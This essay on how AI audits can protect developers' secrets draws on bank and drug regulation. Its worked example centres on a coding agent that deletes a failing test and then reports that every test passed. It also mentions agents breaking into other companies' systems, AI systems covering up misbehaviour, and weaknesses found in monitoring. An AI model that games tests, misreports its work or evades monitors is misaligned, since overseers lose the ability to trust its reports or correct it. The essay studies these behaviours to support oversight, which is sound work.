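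In the Goldman Sachs case, the two men who leaked bank documents got probation and small fines, while the bank that used the documents paid $86.3 million. A law protecting AI audits could likewise focus on anyone who knowingly uses leaked audit material. A rival developer would profit most from a stolen method and has the most money to lose, so a heavy penalty for using it would probably deter more than a longer sentence for the leaker. Any such law would need an exception for warning the authorities, so that an evaluator who discovers that a developer has hidden a serious incident can tell a regulator without risking prison.

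### Independent output checking

Output checking prevents accidental leaks in what the auditor publishes. In data enclaves it relies on fairly clear rules, such as minimum counts, and on checkers who gain nothing by hiding an unwelcome result.

AI audits have no rule for deciding which statements about a training run would help a competitor, and developers check their own redactions. The lack of a rule is the smaller problem, since the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges redactions in prose without one. In its first year of publishing trial reports, the EMA rejected about three-quarters of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed. AI developers may be more careful about what they ask to hide, but no outsider has yet had the power to check.

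### Lawyers' memos

A bank can show a privileged memo to its regulator without waiving the privilege. This rule prevents an unusual kind of leak, in which a secret ends up in court because an auditor read it first. The rule works because Congress wrote it into law, and nothing about it is specific to banks.

Banks can show privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against others. The same protection matters for AI because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation after something goes wrong, so the best account of why an agent broke into another company's systems may be privileged. If sharing that account could forfeit the privilege, a developer's lawyers will advise it to give the auditor a less detailed version. The banking rule covers only officials, so a statute for AI audits would have to cover private auditors too. People suing the developer would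 lose very little, since they had no right to the document before the audit either.

### Rerunning the developer's analysis

FDA statisticians recalculate a drug company's results from patient-level data to catch conclusions that the data don't support. Catching such conclusions is the main reason to let auditors see secrets. Recalculating the results doesn't close off any way for data to leak, though, and it requires the regulator to hold far more confidential data.

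The FDA can redo a drug company's analysis because trials measure outcomes that everyone agreed on beforehand, and because the company can't sell the drug without handing over the data. An AI developer's logs come in whatever format its engineers chose, and an auditor often has to rerun the model as well as the calculations. METR wants investigators of an incident to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reports. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

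An auditor also needs to know that the evidence is real. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors caught the substitution much better when they could see the model's internals, and the layers nearest the input helped most. The models were small classifiers, so the result may not apply to a large language model. Still, it suggests that an auditor who sees only the outputs could verify that the developer's computation was correct without noticing that it was run on a different input.

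### Confidential files from suppliers

A drug master file lets an ingredient supplier show its process to the regulator without revealing it to its customers. AI developers have suppliers too, including firms that build the simulated computer systems used to train and test agents. One partner's misconfigured test environments led to all four break-ins that Anthropic investigated.

Such a firm could file its code and network settings with an auditor and authorise the auditor to consult them when examining each client. The clients wouldn't see the code, and the auditor could spot a faulty setting once instead of waiting for each client to discover it. This requires a reader whom every supplier trusts. In drug regulation that reader is the FDA, which has a legal duty of secrecy. A licensed auditor could do the same for AI if the law imposed a similar duty. A reader with the full file can still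 miss a fault, as happened with the contaminated valsartan, so clients should keep running their own tests.

### Exclusivity

Data exclusivity makes leaked data less useful, though it doesn't prevent leaks. It would do little to protect AI training methods, because they leave no obvious trace in the finished model that a gatekeeper could check.

The same idea might work for private tests. If an auditor's questions leaked in March, a regulator or a large customer could reject scores on those questions from any model trained after March. The leak would still waste the auditor's work, but the developer would gain nothing by cheating on the test.

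### Evaluators who move between rivals

Bank regulators use rotation and cooling-off periods to limit capture, which can happen at an AI developer as easily as at a bank.

But rotation worsens a different leak, from one developer to another. An evaluator who moves to OpenAI after a year inside Anthropic brings a fresh eye, but also whatever she remembers of Anthropic's training methods. A bank examiner who changes banks knows less that the second bank could use, because one bank's problem loans don't teach another how to lend. The labour market is also much narrower in AI, where an evaluator who leaves for industry has only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, all of them rivals.

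This is the companies' main fear about embedded evaluation, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. One idea under discussion is to ban evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. An evaluator then couldn't compare information from both laboratories while working in them, but she could still start at the second the day after leaving the first.

A gap between an evaluator's postings would protect more. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three more would come out in a year, and some of what she knew would be public or obsolete. It would also require more staff. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers takes 30 people. If each spent one year inside a developer and the next on public research, the field would need 60, and METR had about 35 employees earlier this year.

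Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI developers, in either direction. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Waiting periods set by private contract may not be enforceable, because California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that keep people from working for a competitor. Legislators would probably have to put the waiting periods into law.

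### Findings that nobody can enforce

A bank examiner can keep her findings private because the regulator that receives them can lower the bank's rating, fine it or remove its managers. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had such powers but were slow to use them. METR and Apollo Research can't order a developer to do anything. If a developer ignores their findings, they can publish them or stop working with the developer.

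Apollo tried the first option in early December, less than three weeks after announcing its pilot with OpenAI. Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the entire assessment (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

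The published terms support both readings. OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, which lets it provide only a few. But the terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, also list four claims for Apollo to assess, covering training, testing and internal use, and Apollo can't assess all four from one part of one training run. A bank examiner would have demanded the rest. Apollo could only complain in public, though its agreement does give it the right to explain the limits of its work.

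That makes control over publication much more important in AI than in banking. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies were still asking for strict control on October 5. Anthropic says it lets evaluators it has worked with before choose what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

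A new audit firm may well misread what it sees, so a review for errors would help. A right to approve the firm's report goes further, because it takes away the only power the firm has. If Anthropic wants that right over new firms, it could limit it to each firm's first report and disclose it there.

Bank-style confidentiality would make more sense for AI audits if the full report went to someone who could act on it. The proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, would let federal officials see a verifier's complete findings, so the public might lose less when a passage stayed secret. Until such a law passes, an evaluator who agrees to this confidentiality gives up the chance to publicize its findings but doesn't gain a bank regulator's powers.

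### A worked example with two million logs

Suppose a developer has 2 million logs from three months of its staff using coding agents. An engineer has noticed an agent delete a test that its code kept failing, then report that every test had passed. The auditor wants to know how often this happens, and suspects it happens in about one session in 10,000. If she is right, the logs contain about 200 cases.

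She could start with a random sample. The chance that *n* logs contain at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

With 10,000 logs the chance is 63%, and with 30,000 it is 95%. At 40 minutes per log, reading 30,000 would take one person 20,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work. She would expect to find three cases, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,400. She would know that the behaviour exists but not much about how common it is.

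Software can read the whole archive instead. At 15,000 tokens per log, the archive is 30 billion tokens, and reading it would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The logs contain the developer's code and plans, so the software has to run on the developer's premises.

### Whose model reads the logs?

The developer's own model is the easiest choice of reader. It is already on site and is probably familiar with the codebase. Anthropic used Claude to search for further break-ins. But the auditor is looking for a model that hides its mistakes, and the reader might be that model or a closely related one. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. The same month, it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood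 Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also revealed several.

Using a rival's model would avoid any bias a model may have toward others from the same developer, but it normally means sending the logs to the rival. The auditor could instead run an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on the developer's machines with no network connection. She can choose the model, write its instructions, and compare its hash with that of the public version to make sure nobody has altered it. It may be less capable than the developer's best model, so she should run both and review whatever either one flags.

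If together they catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag one innocent log in 1,000, they would flag 180 real cases and about 2,000 innocent logs. A person might check each flagged log in five minutes if the software marks the suspicious passage, so a team of six would need about 30 hours each.

To estimate how many cases the software misses, the auditor plants 100 invented cases in a working copy of the archive without telling the developer which they are. If the software finds 90 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. The 180 confirmed cases would then imply a total of roughly 190 to 220. This works only if the invented cases resemble real ones, and a model may hide mistakes in ways the auditor didn't think of.

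She also has to check that the archive is complete. If the developer's computing records show 2.3 million agent sessions but it has given her only 2 million logs, the missing 300,000 would contain about 30 cases at the same rate, and many more if someone had removed the bad ones. She should ask for the computing records before she starts reading the logs.

### Activations and private tests

An auditor can tell from the logs that an agent deleted a test and claimed success, but perhaps not whether the agent was hiding something. The auditor therefore asks for activations from the 180 confirmed cases and from 180 ordinary sessions for comparison. To collect these, the developer has to rerun each log through the version of the model that produced it.

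The auditor doesn't need activations from every layer, because the layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection tests by Goyal and colleagues. For a model with 10,000 two-byte activations per layer, storing one layer for 360 logs would take about 108 gigabytes, compared with 10.8 terabytes for all 100 layers. She could also ask for a second layer, near the input, on 20 randomly chosen logs to check for substituted data.

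All of this can stay in the building, but the auditor can take out a record of how often the detector gave a high score in each group. The detector should stay, because it has at least 10,000 coefficients and nobody has a good way to check what they reveal. The developer can store it in a sealed file for her next visit and give her its hash.

Finally, the auditor has written 500 test scenarios in which an agent can't make its code pass, and she needs to keep them secret from the developer. The best place to run them is a hardware enclave hosted by a cloud company with no stake in the result, if a frontier model will fit in one. On the developer's machines, she could safely use each scenario only once.

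The auditor can make the full set of scenarios last for five audits by using 100 at a time. If the scenarios provoke the behaviour 3% of the time, a batch of 100 has a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

| | Logs | Activations | Private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Developer's premises, no network connection | The same machines, running the old model version | A neutral hardware enclave if the model fits; otherwise the developer's machines |
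| People | Six auditors, with an engineer on call | Two of the auditors and one engineer | Two auditors who wrote the tests; developer staff approve the code but see no questions |
| What may leave | Rates, ranges and categories; invented reconstructions | Detector results for each group | Number of failures and number of attempts |
| What must stay | Logs and the list of flagged cases | Activations and the trained detector | Questions stay with the auditor, weights with the developer |

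The public report could state that the model hid a failed test about once in 10,000 internal sessions, and that the developer's own monitor caught a third of the confirmed cases. Regulators and customers would learn a good deal from these figures, with almost nothing given away to competitors. The report would leave out the total number of sessions, 2 million, which would reveal how heavily the developer uses its own agents.

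If the logs came from the public instead, a separate checker would have to make sure no example could identify a user. Differential privacy would make the main figure only slightly less accurate, since an error of about 6 is small relative to a count of 180.

### Where published proposals disagree

Brundage and colleagues would probably accept most of this plan. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share at all. That could work well for a training recipe, when the auditor only needs to know whether the recipe rewarded agents for passing tests. It would be a poor choice for investigating suspected cover-ups, because the model writing the summary might also cover things up.

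Gomez and colleagues would give more of the work to the developer's own internal auditors, who report to the board. In one version, an employee leads the audit and outside specialists join with access to fewer of the most sensitive records. Fewer outsiders would then learn the developer's secrets. But employees might go easy on their employer, and Brundage and colleagues insist on independent outsiders.

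In the example, internal auditors could check the 2,180 flagged logs if the outside auditor planted the invented cases and verified the archive's size. Suppose the internal auditors dismissed 50 of the 180 real cases as false alarms. The outside auditor would need to reread only about 120 of the 2,050 dismissed logs, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 50. That would take her ten hours and expose a small fraction of the archive.

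Researchers disagree about how deep an auditor's access should be. The highest level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues found that extra transcripts or computing power could sometimes replace deeper access. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, using more layers didn't always help, but using a larger detector did. The two groups are asking partly different questions. Charnock and colleagues want to find hidden dangerous abilities that can't be found by reading more logs. Fine-tuning can reveal those abilities, but an auditor counting deleted tests doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

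Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they examine, but it pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this conflict when it announced the deal and said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a small audit firm might not be, so pooled funding would matter more for small firms.

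### Who should settle disputes over redactions?

Suppose the auditor writes in a draft report that the agents began deleting tests after the developer started rewarding them for finishing quickly. The developer wants the sentence removed because it reveals a training method. The auditor thinks it is the most important sentence in the report, because other developers may be making the same mistake. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk leads to arguments.

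| Who decides | Where this applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | It judges its own case |
| The developer's executives, then a board committee | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | The committee may share the blame |
| A government official | The FRONTIER Act, if it passes; the EMA for drug trials | Needs a law, and is open to political pressure |
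| The evaluator | Apparently, one contract already in use | It gains from a striking report and bears none of the loss |

Stan reports that Reuters saw a contract that lets review firms publish confidential details without the developer's permission. According to the contract's text, some laboratories already use it. If that is accurate, some developers have accepted terms far looser than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has announced. A developer would probably not agree to such terms for an auditor with access to its training methods.

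Evaluators can also comment on redactions without deciding what is redacted, as METR (2026) did in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Such comments can embarrass a developer, but the redacted passage stays hidden. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators' conditions.

A neutral panel would be better than any of these for serious disputes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes something close to one for audits of research contributions inside an AI company. Its review board rules on appeals against the findings, and can look at notes or recordings of the audit and assign a separate team to repeat it. Any restrictions the audit imposed normally stay in force during the appeal, so the people under audit gain nothing by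 dragging it out.

The proposal deals with disputed findings, so its rule on delay would need changing for disputed redactions. Keeping a passage hidden throughout an appeal lets the developer benefit from a slow process, but publishing it immediately reveals it to competitors even if the developer later wins. The passage should therefore stay hidden for a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days, while the rest of the report is published with a note that an appeal is under way. If the developer causes the panel to miss the deadline, the auditor's wording should stand.

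Three people could do the job by reading the disputed passages on the developer's premises, under the same confidentiality rules as the auditor, and asking how much each passage would help a competitor or an attacker and how much the finding depends on it. They could often choose a vaguer wording instead of either side's version. In the example, the report might say that the behaviour "began after a change in how the developer rewarded speed". Other developers would then know what to look for in their own training without learning how the reward worked.

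The panel's members would need to know enough about training to recognise a valuable secret, and most people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to. Waiting periods would help, as would a rule that neither side may choose all three members. A levy on every developer could fund the panel, so that no single company could punish an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing funds. Brundage and colleagues already propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would work to government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. This nonprofit would be well suited to host the panel, but it would have to keep disciplining auditors separate from hearing their appeals.
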